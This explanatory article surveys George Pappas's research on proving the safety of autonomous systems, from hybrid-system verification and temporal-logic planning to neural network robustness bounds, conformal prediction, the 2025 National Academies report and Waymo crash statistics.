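# George J. Pappas on assuring the safety of autonomous systems that learn

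## Hybrid systems: proving safety when the model is known

George J. Pappas is a control theorist at the University of Pennsylvania who works on guaranteeing the safety of autonomous machines such as robots, self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots. Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with feedback, which means measuring what a machine is doing and correcting it. Pappas holds that machines with components trained on data need explicit safety mechanisms, and that engineers should build them from control theory, mathematical proof and measured uncertainty. His earlier research was on machines with no learned parts, which he and his co-authors could often prove safe outright.

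Pappas wrote his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Shankar Sastry, and has taught at Penn for more than two decades. In July 2025 he received an award for mentoring graduate students. In an interview about the award, Penn Engineering Today's *George Pappas Receives IEEE Kirchmayer Award* (2025), he described the research communities he has helped to build. He said that universities praise work between disciplines, but hiring, promotion, publishing and awards still mostly follow disciplinary lines, so young researchers in between need an intellectual home. He first named the cyber-physical systems community, which joins computer science to the modelling and control of physical machines. Learning and Control, which combines modern AI methods with control theory, came later. In May 2025 he and his colleagues launched an initiative on neuro-symbolic systems, which aims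 to unify machine learning with symbolic reasoning and software. Penn hosted a conference on neuro-symbolic systems the same month, the second in its series, according to NeuS's *Draft Program* (2025).

### Software that switches, physics that flows

The oldest of these communities grew up around the difficulty of analyzing hybrid systems, which combine continuous and discrete behavior. "Physical system is continuous, software is discrete", Pappas wrote on a slide for a 2003 summer school, *An introduction to hybrid systems theory and applications*. A temperature or a position changes smoothly, while a program jumps from one mode to another. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) gives the example of a car engine with a microprocessor that regulates its fuel injection. Control theorists knew a great deal about feedback and stability in continuous systems, and computer scientists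 knew how to check discrete ones, but neither theory covered systems that were both.

A thermostat is one of the simplest hybrid systems. Suppose the room warms towards 30 degrees when the heater is on and cools towards 10 when it is off. The temperature T then obeys dT/dt = k(30 − T) in the first mode and dT/dt = k(10 − T) in the second, where k measures how quickly the room responds. The software turns the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 18.

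A safety requirement is a condition that must hold at every moment, such as the room staying between 17 and 23 degrees. The reachable set contains every state the system can get to from its permitted starting states. Verifying safety means showing that the reachable set contains no unsafe states. Formal verification proves this mathematically for every behaviour of the model, whereas simulating a thousand evenings would check only a thousand behaviours.

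Suppose the temperature starts between 18 and 22 degrees. If the heater is on, the temperature rises, because it is below 30, until it reaches 22 and the heater goes off. If the heater is off, the temperature falls, because it is above 10, until it reaches 18 and the heater comes on. The temperature therefore always stays between 18 and 22, which is within the safe range with a full degree to spare on either side. The proof doesn't depend on the value of k, so it holds whether the room takes minutes or hours to warm.

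Pappas's lecture included a less obvious case, a simplified nuclear reactor that must stay between 510 and 550 degrees. Either of two control rods can cool it, but not both at once, and a rod that has just come out cannot go back in for 10 minutes. If the reactor reaches 550 with neither rod available, the plant has to shut down. A verification algorithm proved that this cannot happen in the model, and simple arithmetic shows why. With no rod in, the temperature obeys dT/dt = 0.1T − 50, so its excess over 500 grows exponentially, and the climb from 510 to 550 takes 10 ln 5, or about 16 minutes. By then even the rod that came out last has been available for about six minutes.

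Verification can also produce a design rule. In another of the lecture's examples, a train signals its approach 1,000 metres from a crossing and travels at up to 50 metres per second. The gate takes 10 seconds to come down and must be fully closed whenever the train is within 10 metres. HyTech, a verification program for hybrid systems, returned a limit of 49/5, or 9.8, seconds on how long the gate's controller may wait before giving the command to close. A hand calculation gives the same limit, since the fastest train covers the first 990 metres in 19.8 seconds and the gate needs 10 of them.

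A computer can find such answers with the procedure Pappas taught in the next lecture, *Transition systems, temporal logic, refinement notions* (2003). The program begins with the set of starting states and repeatedly adds every state the system can reach in one more step. The system is unsafe if the set ever includes an unsafe state, and safe if a step adds nothing new before then. With finitely many states, the procedure must end because the set cannot grow forever. But a temperature has infinitely many possible values, and the procedure is then not guaranteed to stop.

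The reachability question is undecidable for some hybrid systems, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. In his third lecture, *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems for verification* (2003), Pappas told students that this is true of systems with several ordinary clocks and one variable that can run at two different speeds and keeps its value when its speed changes.

### Checking a simpler model

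Abstraction gets around this by replacing the infinitely many physical states with a simpler model that a computer can check. For the thermostat, the temperature scale can be divided into five bands: below 17, 17 to 18, 18 to 22, 22 to 23, and above 23, with 18 and 22 themselves in the middle band. Pairing each band with "heater on" or "heater off" gives ten states. The only transition out of "on, middle band" is to "off, middle band", and the only transition out of that state is back again. The search therefore ends after two states, neither of which is unsafe.

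*Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (2000), by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger, Gerardo Lafferriere and Pappas, surveyed and unified the known results on which classes of hybrid system can be reduced to purely discrete ones while preserving every property definable in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. Each class requires either simple physics or simple switching. The physics is simple if, for instance, every continuous variable is a clock or changes at a rate within fixed bounds. With simple switching, the physics can be richer, but every switch must put the continuous state into a set fixed in advance, so the continuous state before the switch has, in effect, no influence on what follows. The thermostat meets this second requirement because its temperature follows an exponential curve but is always exactly 22 or exactly 18 just after a switch.

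These classes leave out even some simple systems. In the third lecture, Pappas showed a two-variable system that traces a spiral, for which the standard algorithm keeps dividing the plane into smaller regions and never finishes. Such spirals occur in everyday systems. A car's suspension settling after a bump traces one when its height is plotted against its vertical speed.

Often, though, an engineer doesn't need the model to match the system exactly. Pappas's example was a parking meter that counts from 0 to 60. A coarser model has two states, "0" and "many", and from "many" a tick of the clock may lead to either. The coarse model can do everything the real meter can, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the meter. But the model can also expire one tick after the driver puts in a coin, which the real meter cannot, so unsafe behavior found in the model may be a false alarm.

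The coarse meter still has to show exactly what the real one shows, "active" or "expired", but exact agreement is hard to achieve for a physical quantity. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) relaxed this requirement. Under its definition, a simple model approximately simulates a complicated system with precision δ if their outputs start no more than δ apart and, for every step the complicated system takes, the simple model has a matching step that keeps their outputs within δ from then on. The complicated system's reachable set then lies within δ of the simple model's. The complicated system is therefore safe if the simple model's reachable set is more than δ from the unsafe set.

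Suppose a fuller model of the heated room includes the walls, the radiator and the lag of the sensor, and the one-variable thermostat model tracks its air temperature to within 0.5 degrees. The simple model stays between 18 and 22 degrees, so the fuller one stays between 17.5 and 22.5. The nearest unsafe temperature is 1 degree outside the simple model's range, which is more than 0.5, so we can prove the fuller model safe without computing what it can reach. If the precision were 1.2 degrees, the test would fail because the abstraction would be too rough to prove safety, though the room could still be safe.

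Someone still has to prove the 0.5 bound. Girard and Pappas acknowledged that computing the exact distance between two reachable sets is impossible for most infinite systems, so they looked for an upper bound. They used a function of the two systems' states that is never smaller than the gap between their outputs. As both systems move, the simple model can always keep this function from increasing, so if the function starts at 0.5, the gap can never exceed 0.5. Control theorists have long used such functions to prove stability, and here they replace an exhaustive search. This matters because, as Girard and Pappas noted, verification of continuous systems had succeeded only with small numbers of continuous variables. Switching adds a complication, since two models half a degree apart will reach 22 degrees at different moments. *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (Girard,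 Julius and Pappas, 2007) extended the framework to systems that switch.

### From a formula to a controller

"Stay between 17 and 23" is a very simple requirement. A robot may have to visit places in a certain order, or keep out of one room until it has been to another, and temporal logic can express this precisely. Besides "and", "or" and "not" it has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The formula

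¬A U B

reads "stay out of area A until you reach area B". It also requires that the robot does reach B at some point, so a robot that sits still for ever outside both areas violates it.

One can use a requirement in this form to construct a controller that meets it, not just to check a finished one. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots* (2009), Fainekos, Girard, Pappas and colleagues showed how to do this for a robot with inertia, which cannot change its velocity instantly. Their example is a robot on a flat floor with four marked areas. It starts in area 1 and must visit areas 2, 3 and 4 in that order, then return to area 1 and stay there, avoiding areas 2 and 3 on the way back.

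They first pretend that the robot has no inertia and can take on any velocity up to a limit. This imaginary robot is an abstraction in the sense of the 2007 work. They then derive a tracking controller that keeps the real robot within a fixed distance of the imaginary one, provided the real robot can accelerate hard enough. The distance is proportional to the speed limit, so a slower robot tracks more closely. Next they redraw the map, using this distance to shrink every area the robot must visit and enlarge every area it must avoid. If the imaginary robot obeys the formula on the redrawn map, the real one obeys it on the original.

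The remaining task is to find a route. The method divides the redrawn floor into cells and records which cells share an edge. In the example, this gives a graph of 40 cells and 73 connections. The formula is translated into an automaton, a small machine with five states that accepts exactly the routes that satisfy the formula. Combining the graph with the automaton gives 205 states, and a standard shortest-path search through them finds a route of 22 moves that ends back in area 1. In each cell before the last, a simple feedback law steers the robot to the edge shared with the next cell. In the last cell, a different law holds the robot there. The finished controller is itself a hybrid system, with continuous steering inside each cell and a discrete switch at each border.

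The method is cautious, as the 0.5-degree test was. If the search finds no route, none exists on the redrawn map, but a robot with tighter tracking might still manage the task. Fainekos and colleagues also thought temporal logic would suit people talking to future robots, because its inventors had designed it to resemble natural language. Researchers have since used it in guardrails for robots run by language models.

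### What the proofs assume

All of these guarantees depend on conditions stated in the papers. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes how to generate controllers for robots that respond to what their sensors detect, for example in search and rescue. The guarantee holds once someone has supplied a model of the robot, a class of admissible environments and the task.

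The thermostat example shows why the model must match the room. If someone leaves a window open on a winter night, the room tends towards 16 degrees instead of 30, even with the heater at full power. The temperature then drops below 17, which violates the requirement. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a room that warms towards 30. The approximate method doesn't help here, because it tolerates a discrepancy between model and room only if someone has bounded it beforehand, and nobody had allowed for an open window.

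Someone also has to choose the requirement before proving that the system meets it, as someone chose 17 and 23 for the thermostat. If the real worry was that frequent switching would wear out the heater, a correct proof about the temperature doesn't help. An engineer can write down nearly everything that matters for a thermostat or a railway gate. This is much harder for a car in traffic. The requirement involves pedestrians, whom the car has to recognise from camera images, and a neural network in the control loop leaves even the car itself without a tractable model.

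In the 2025 interview with Penn Engineering Today, Pappas said that ten years earlier a robotics curriculum dealt mostly with basic abilities, such as getting a robot from one place to another inside a warehouse, where everything has its fixed place. Since then, he said, data-driven methods, especially deep learning, have brought robots into the real world, where nobody can list every admissible environment in advance.

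## Deep learning in the feedback loop: robust control and statistical guarantees

Pappas took up this problem in *Safe Autonomy with Deep Learning in Feedback Loop*, a keynote at the 2020 International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems. He wrote in the abstract that deep learning had become one of the main ways autonomous robots sense their surroundings, and he expected it to soon displace model-based designs in planning and control. But driverless cars had crashed, and researchers had fooled deep networks with small, deliberate changes to their inputs, known as adversarial attacks. Pappas concluded that learned perception is brittle and that its errors lead to "catastrophic decisions".

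The feedback loop makes these errors dangerous. Photo software that labels a pedestrian as a shadow only misfiles a picture. In a car, the planner uses that label to decide whether to brake, so the car keeps going and is a few metres closer to the pedestrian when the camera takes its next image.

Pappas proposed using robust control, which deals with every disturbance within a stated bound, to analyse how much a network's output can change when its input is disturbed. Because some error will always remain, he also wanted robots to build maps that record what nearby objects are and how uncertain each label is, and to use planners that reason formally about that uncertainty. He gave another keynote on the theme at a National Science Foundation meeting in 2022, with an almost identical abstract titled *Safe Autonomy with Deep Learning in the Feedback Loop*.

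### Replacing a network with inequalities

Control engineers often work with a part that nobody can model exactly, such as a sticky valve. They may still know a limit on its behaviour, for instance that the flow never changes by more than the command does. A quadratic constraint expresses such a limit as an inequality containing squares and products, and anything proved from that inequality also holds for the real valve.

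Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, treated neural networks in the same way. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by trained weights, adds constants, and passes every resulting sum x through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, y = max(0, x). The weights are easy to analyse because they are linear, and the difficulty comes from the kink in every ReLU. But a ReLU always satisfies three conditions:

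y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y(y − x) = 0

The equation holds only when y is 0 or x, and the two inequalities mean that y must be the larger of the two. The conditions therefore define the ReLU exactly and can replace it in a proof.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the output can exceed some limit while the input varies within a given range. The range can also be written as a quadratic condition, since "x is between −1 and 1" means the same as (x + 1)(1 − x) ≥ 0. The method then looks for a multiplier for each condition, such that the multiplied conditions add up to a proof of the limit. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem that standard software can solve to the global optimum. The software can also keep lowering the limit until no proof exists, which gives the tightest bound the method can reach. A failed search doesn't mean that the network is unsafe, since it may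 be a false alarm, as with the two-state parking meter.

The network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has two ReLUs and computes the absolute value of x. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, is 1.

The quick way to bound this constant is to multiply the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the most its weights can stretch any vector. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long. The second layer adds two numbers, which can also stretch a vector by √2. The product is 2, twice the true value. The second layer only reaches √2 when both of its inputs change by the same amount in the same direction, which never happens here because when one ReLU's output rises, the other's falls or stays at zero.

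Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, used a semidefinite program instead. It relies on the fact that a ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input, and never further. Let x change by d, the first ReLU's output by a and the second's by b. Then a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0. Multiplying both by 2 gives

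d² − (a + b)² = 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b) + (d − a + b)²

None of the three terms on the right can be negative, so the change in the output, a + b, is never larger in size than d. This proves the bound of 1, which is exact. In a real network the software has to find thousands of such multipliers.

A tighter Lipschitz constant gives a stronger guarantee. If a classifier has Lipschitz constant L and its top score exceeds the next by m, no perturbation smaller than m/(√2 L) can change its answer, so halving L doubles the perturbation it provably withstands. When the network is a controller, the constant limits how much an input error can change its output, and engineers need that limit to prove that the loop is stable.

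The 2019 Lipschitz paper also offered a variant meant to be more accurate, with extra conditions linking pairs of neurons, but it turned out to be wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample, a two-neuron network that closely follows a cosine curve, whose slope reaches 1. The variant would certify any Lipschitz constant for this network, however small, because the linking conditions hold for the values of two neurons but not for changes in those values. The version without these conditions, which gave the bound of 1 above, is sound.

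The verification paper measured how far the bounds exceed the true maximum output. On random networks with 10 inputs and two hidden layers, the true maximum averaged 2.04. The semidefinite bound averaged 2.52, and a linear programming method that needs less computation gave 7.62. Computing the exact maximum took 26 seconds, and solving the semidefinite program took 8. With five hidden layers, there was no exact value for comparison, and the semidefinite bound had grown to 219 and the linear programming bound to 3,005.

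Fazlyab and his co-authors also put a network, with 48 neurons in its hidden layers, into a feedback loop. They trained it on 6,284 examples to imitate a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. The system it controlled had two variables that would drift away from zero if left alone. They proved that if both variables start within 0.65 of zero, they are still within 0.65 one step later, and therefore at every step after that. This is a reachability proof of the kind Pappas taught in 2003, with a neural network inside the loop. The requirement allowed both variables to reach 5, although no controller with the permitted force could have held the second one there.

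### Larger networks and larger disturbances

The computing time of a traditional semidefinite program grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. In 2019 Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues bounded a network of 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting its 500 layers into groups of five and multiplying the groups' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying norms. A single layer of 3,000 neurons, which they could not split this way, took just as long. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still rated semidefinite methods far less scalable than multiplying norms.

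Most of the leading verifiers instead use bound propagation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the network layer by layer. This is fast, but it treats the neurons separately, so its bounds can be very loose when a limit applies to all the inputs together. For example, if a perturbation can have any direction but only a certain total length, the permitted inputs form a ball, and bound propagation replaces the ball with the box around it. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the corners of the box are about 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

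Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *SDP-CROWN*. They used a semidefinite program to derive a bound for the ball, then built that bound into bound propagation, which added one parameter per layer. They tested the method on an image classifier with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, whereas earlier semidefinite methods became impractical above about 10,000 neurons. For 63.5% of the test images, they could prove that the network gives the right answer under every permitted perturbation, taking 73 seconds per image. Three leading bound-propagation methods could prove this for only 2.5% to 6% of the images. A crude bound can do better than a sophisticated one that ignores the ball's shape, since multiplying norms was enough to verify 47.5% of the images almost instantly.

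Verifiers now also accept many more kinds of network than the plain layered ones of 2019. The winner of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, supports convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which makes sense because users will rely on the tools' proofs. Ladner and his colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem". One difficulty they describe is that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round at every step. Very close to the edge of a requirement, a network running on a real machine can therefore behave differently from the one in the proof.

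Even with faster verifiers, a typical robustness certificate covers only images in which each pixel differs by at most a small amount from a known image. That includes sensor noise and many adversarial attacks. But dusk or heavy rain changes nearly every pixel by much more, and a child stepping out from behind a van also changes the correct answer. The certificate would not cover any of these cases, even if the network passed at every image in its test set.

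Researchers can extend the method to some real changes of scene by putting a generative network in front of the classifier, a technique Chiu and colleagues mention. The generative network produces images from a few settings, which might include brightness or camera angle, and the verifier checks every setting within a range. The proof covers only scenes the generative network can produce, so researchers must also show that those scenes include real dusk.

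### Measuring the error

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey Pappas co-authored, explains a statistical method that does not require analysing the network's internals or describing every disturbance. The method derives a guarantee from the network's errors on data held back from training. It uses only the network's outputs, so the network can be of any size or type.

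Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now. Engineers take 99 past predictions, compare each with where the pedestrian actually went, and sort the 99 errors by size. For a failure rate of 5%, they take the 95th smallest error, say 0.4 metres. The next prediction will be off by at most 0.4 metres with a probability of at least 95%. If the car has to stay 1 metre away from the pedestrian, the planner keeps it at least 1.4 metres from the predicted position.

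If the new prediction comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error. In general, with K old errors and a failure rate of δ, the rule is to use the old error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The planner can treat the 0.4 metres like any other bounded disturbance. Fainekos and his colleagues enlarged every area their robot had to avoid by its tracking error, and a planner can enlarge those areas again by the prediction error. A plan that satisfies a temporal-logic formula on the redrawn map also satisfies it in the real world whenever the prediction bound holds. For a whole journey, the bound has to cover all the predictions the plan depends on at once. Engineers can get such a bound by recording the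 largest error from each past journey and ranking those errors.

Lindemann and colleagues did this in a small simulation. A robot had to come within 0.6 units of one target at step 5 and another at step 15, with a probability of at least 95%, but could locate the targets only with noisy sensors. They ranked the larger of the two sensor errors in each calibration sample to get an error bound C, and had the planner pass within 0.6 − C of the sensed positions. To check C, they repeated the calibration and a test 500 times for each of three sample sizes. The bound held in 96.3% of the tests with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Differences of about a percentage point from 95% are expected by chance in 500 tests. The calibration and test data came from the same distribution, as the method assumes, so the results confirm the method only under that assumption.

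A 5% failure rate is far too high for a car driving among pedestrians, and lower rates need much more data. The rule gives a finite answer only if the number of errors, K, is at least (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the failure rate. The minimum is 19 errors for a rate of 5% and 999,999 for a rate of one in a million.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 errors, the true rate for one set is typically about two percentage points above or below 95%. Engineers who want 99% confidence that their own car reaches 95% can choose a higher-ranked error. With 1,000 errors, the simplest correction in the survey uses the 999th instead of the 951st.

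The guarantee is also an average over situations. If one prediction in ten happens at night, a bound that holds 97% of the time by day and 77% at night still holds 95% of the time overall. Lindemann and colleagues describe variants that widen the margin where a second model predicts larger errors. These help in practice, but the guarantee remains an average, because no method can guarantee 95% for each possible input without further assumptions.

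### When the robot changes how people move

All of this depends on the new prediction coming from the same conditions as the old ones. A change in those conditions is called a distribution shift, and a robot can cause one itself. Suppose the 99 errors come from a car that drove close to pedestrians, who mostly stood still and waited for it to pass. The engineers add the 0.4-metre margin, the car keeps its distance, and people start to cross in front of it. The old errors were measured on people who waited, so the 95% is no longer guaranteed. The engineers can calibrate again with the new behaviour, but that gives a new margin, which people may also respond to.

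Robust conformal prediction allows for a shift of limited size. If the engineers are sure that the probability of any event differs by at most 3 percentage points between the road and the calibration data, they can keep the 95% guarantee by taking the 98th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 95th. If the shift could be as large as 5 points, no finite margin is enough, because the whole 5% might consist of enormous errors. The engineers also have to know beforehand how large the shift could be, and it is hard to see how they could know this about pedestrians who have never met the new car.

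When only the mix of situations changes, as when a car drives more at night, engineers can give more weight to the calibration errors from situations that have become more common. This needs less caution, but engineers must know how much more common those situations are, and predictions in each situation must be as accurate as before. Lindemann and colleagues cite an extension to feedback loops, where the system's own decisions change the mix. That extension doesn't obviously help if people start to behave differently in the same situation.

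Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift. The car checks each prediction against what happened and adjusts its margin. With a target failure rate of 5% and a typical small step size, a miss lowers the failure rate used to set the margin by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the margin, and a hit raises that rate by 0.05 points. Nineteen hits cancel one miss, so in the long run about one prediction in 20 fails, however people behave. But the guarantee applies only to the long-run average, and misses may cluster just after conditions change. The car also widens its margin only after a pedestrian has been outside it.

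## The 2025 case for bringing machine learning under safety engineering

By 2025 engineers had begun to use language models to control robots, and Pappas extended his argument to these models. In *Control for A.I. Safety*, an April 2025 lecture at the University of California, San Diego, he listed four dangers of letting AI control physical systems. He had described two of them, large error rates and a lack of robustness, in 2020. The other two, hallucinations and jailbreaking, came with language models. Hallucinations are plausible but false output, and jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model does what its safety training should prevent. He wrote in the abstract that safety requires "a paradigm shift from traditional A.I. development toward robust safety mechanisms".

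Pappas proposed safety filters, which check each action a learned component chooses and change or block the dangerous ones. He named three tools for building them. Integral quadratic constraints (the abstract prints "integrated") apply the inequalities from his neural network papers to a component's behaviour over time instead of at one instant. Temporal logic synthesis derives a controller from a formula, as it did for the robot that had to visit areas 2, 3 and 4. Control barrier functions measure the margin to danger and limit a machine's commands so that the margin never falls below zero. He also wanted filters to preserve the usefulness of AI, so a filter that kept a robot safe by never letting it move would not be acceptable. He gave the lecture again in July as a conference plenary, with the same abstract.

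### The committee's diagnosis

Pappas also chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The Academies are private institutions that advise the United States on science, engineering and medicine. The ten people who completed the study came from universities, IBM and Microsoft. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for it. Because it is a consensus report, its findings are the National Academies' position, and Pappas might have put some of them differently. The committee considered only physical harm to people, property and the environment. It did not cover chatbots or the wider debate about AI safety, and it described the field as of the end of 2024.

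The committee illustrated the gap by comparing image classifiers with safety-critical systems. The best classifier it cited scores 97% on ImageNet, a standard test, but safety-critical systems are commonly required to have an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The 97% is generous because it counts an answer as right if the true label is among the classifier's five best guesses.

The first number is a share of pictures, whereas engineers usually state a figure like 10⁻⁹ as dangerous failures per hour of operation. One mislabelled picture rarely causes a crash, but a car that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. At an error rate of 3%, it would mislabel about 1,000 of them, and the rest of the system would have to make practically all of those errors harmless.

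According to the National Academies committee, existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap alone, so engineers must design systems that are safer than their learned parts. They could add sensors, such as radar, that still work when the camera fails. Six sensors that each missed 3% of obstacles would together miss fewer than one in a billion if their misses were independent, but in practice they are not, because heavy rain can impair several sensors at once. The learned component could also report how uncertain it is, so that the car can slow down and look again.

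Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in the cases that matter most, just as an overall 95% guarantee can hide much worse predictions at night. The committee found that current components fall short partly because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. It wanted engineers to verify accuracy throughout a system's operational domain, the conditions it is meant for.

In its first finding, the National Academies committee reported minimal interaction between machine learning researchers and safety engineers, who have different methods, standards and cultures. Safety engineers write a specification for each part and work through the ways it could fail. Machine learning researchers usually start from existing data and compete on benchmark scores.

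Pappas described the same divide at a webinar about the report, which Frueh (2025) covered for the Academies in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. He said that safety engineers restrict the domain until they get the safety they need, whereas machine learning researchers want a model that generalizes to every environment. The thermostat and the railway crossing were restricted domains. He also saw a "critical gap" between the performance of machine learning and what people expect of a safety-critical system. The committee offered extra safeguards as one possibility among several, but Pappas said that engineers need safety filters and guardrails every time they use machine learning in a safety-critical setting. He called this the most immediate challenge.

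### What the committee asked for

Safety engineers traditionally follow the V-model, working down from requirements to detailed design, building the system, and working back up to test each level against its specification. A learned component doesn't fit this process, because nobody can write down what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, so the training data is in effect the specification. The National Academies committee therefore suggested starting with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a crossing in the rain, and setting an accuracy target and data requirements for each. A separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own test data, so the two teams are less likely to overlook the same thing.

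Each component would also need a detector for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the system would need another for conditions outside its operational domain. These detectors are often learned too, and they make errors. Engineers can estimate a novelty detector's error rate by holding back some kinds of object during training, but they have to assume that future unfamiliar inputs will resemble the ones they held back. The committee stated that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

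The National Academies committee thought formal proof was of limited help with the learned parts themselves, so engineers have to rely on testing. It judged verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models and considered it infeasible to scale them up to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models. The later result by Chiu and his colleagues, on a classifier with 65,000 neurons, doesn't change that assessment much.

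The research agenda lists ten gaps, including verification, tools for specifying data, ways to detect when a network relies on the background (for example, recognising bears by the snow behind them), and general methods for representing and calibrating uncertainty. The committee also wanted new benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm an error could do in each. Researchers would have to keep the risk, which is harm multiplied by probability, below a limit even if the mix of scenarios changed, so a detector could not make up for missing pedestrians in fog by doing well on sunny days.

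The National Academies committee wanted manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe before it comes into broad use, instead of leaving investigators to examine it after accidents. It suggested something like a driving test, held on special test sites and in detailed simulations. Experts would change the scenarios regularly so that companies could not build a system just to pass. Companies would also monitor their systems in use, retest them after changes, and report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, as happens in aviation. The committee also asked standards bodies to reconcile general rules for AI with the existing rules for cars, medical devices and other sectors, and asked universities to teach machine learning and system safety together at graduate level.

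There is little public evidence that governments have acted on this. Carchidi (2026) cited the committee in proposing that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on neuro-symbolic AI for safety-critical uses. The proposal appeared in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, a think tank, which did not adopt it as its official position.

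### Three billion hours

Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours in any practical amount of time. If a machine fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of no failure in n hours is e^(−rn). This drops to 5% when rn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after n hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is at most

r ≤ 3/n

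Testers would need about three billion hours of driving without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single car driving day and night would take 342,000 years, and 10,000 cars would take 34. One failure during testing would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. The calculation also assumes that neither the machine nor its surroundings change during testing.

Engineers can try to shorten the process by choosing the tests well. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes a method that runs a driving system through 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each (about half an hour of driving), weights the cases by importance and converts the results into an accident rate. But the estimate depends on how well the cases and their weights represent real traffic, and it leaves out any kind of failure that none of the cases can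 trigger.

Knowing the design can reduce the testing needed much further. Suppose a car has a separate emergency brake with its own radar, and the car hits someone only if the main system fails and the brake then fails too. One collision in a billion hours is then the product of two modest requirements, that the main system fails at most once in 10,000 hours and the brake at most once in 100,000 emergencies. By the same 3/n rule, engineers could support these with 30,000 hours of driving and 300,000 staged emergencies without a failure. The confidence that both requirements hold is at least 90%, slightly less than before, but the driving required falls by a factor of 100,000.

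The saving depends on the staged emergencies resembling those in which the main system fails. If fog blinds both the camera and the radar, or both systems share a power supply that cuts out, the multiplication is wrong. Testing each part separately would not reveal this, so someone has to analyse the design for common causes of failure. The brake may also be simple enough for a reachability proof that covers every speed and distance in its model, even if the main network is far too large for one. The tests then have to show that the real radar and brakes behave as the model assumes.

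### What a fleet's record can show

A critic could reply that this puts too much faith in models. A proof about a simplified brake holds only for that simplified brake, just as the thermostat proof held only for a room with its windows shut. Cars on real streets meet conditions the engineers forgot to model, including the surprises that the committee said nobody can check for in advance.

The critic could also question the target. The National Academies committee defined safety as risk below a level that society tolerates, and society tolerates human drivers. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. At 30 miles an hour, that is several hundred times the target rate of one in a billion hours. Driverless cars could save many lives while falling far short of that target.

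Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the best-documented record. Its researchers published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven groups of crash types. The largest reduction compared with human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

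Outside researchers have since found a similar advantage. Driverless-car companies must report many minor incidents that a human driver would never take to the police, which biases the raw data. To correct for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the incident descriptions and judged that only 22% were, or might be, serious enough to report to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars therefore had about 64 crashes, and human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, a difference far too large to be chance.

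Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. For ordinary crashes in the cities where Waymo operates, this record is better evidence of safety than any proof described so far.

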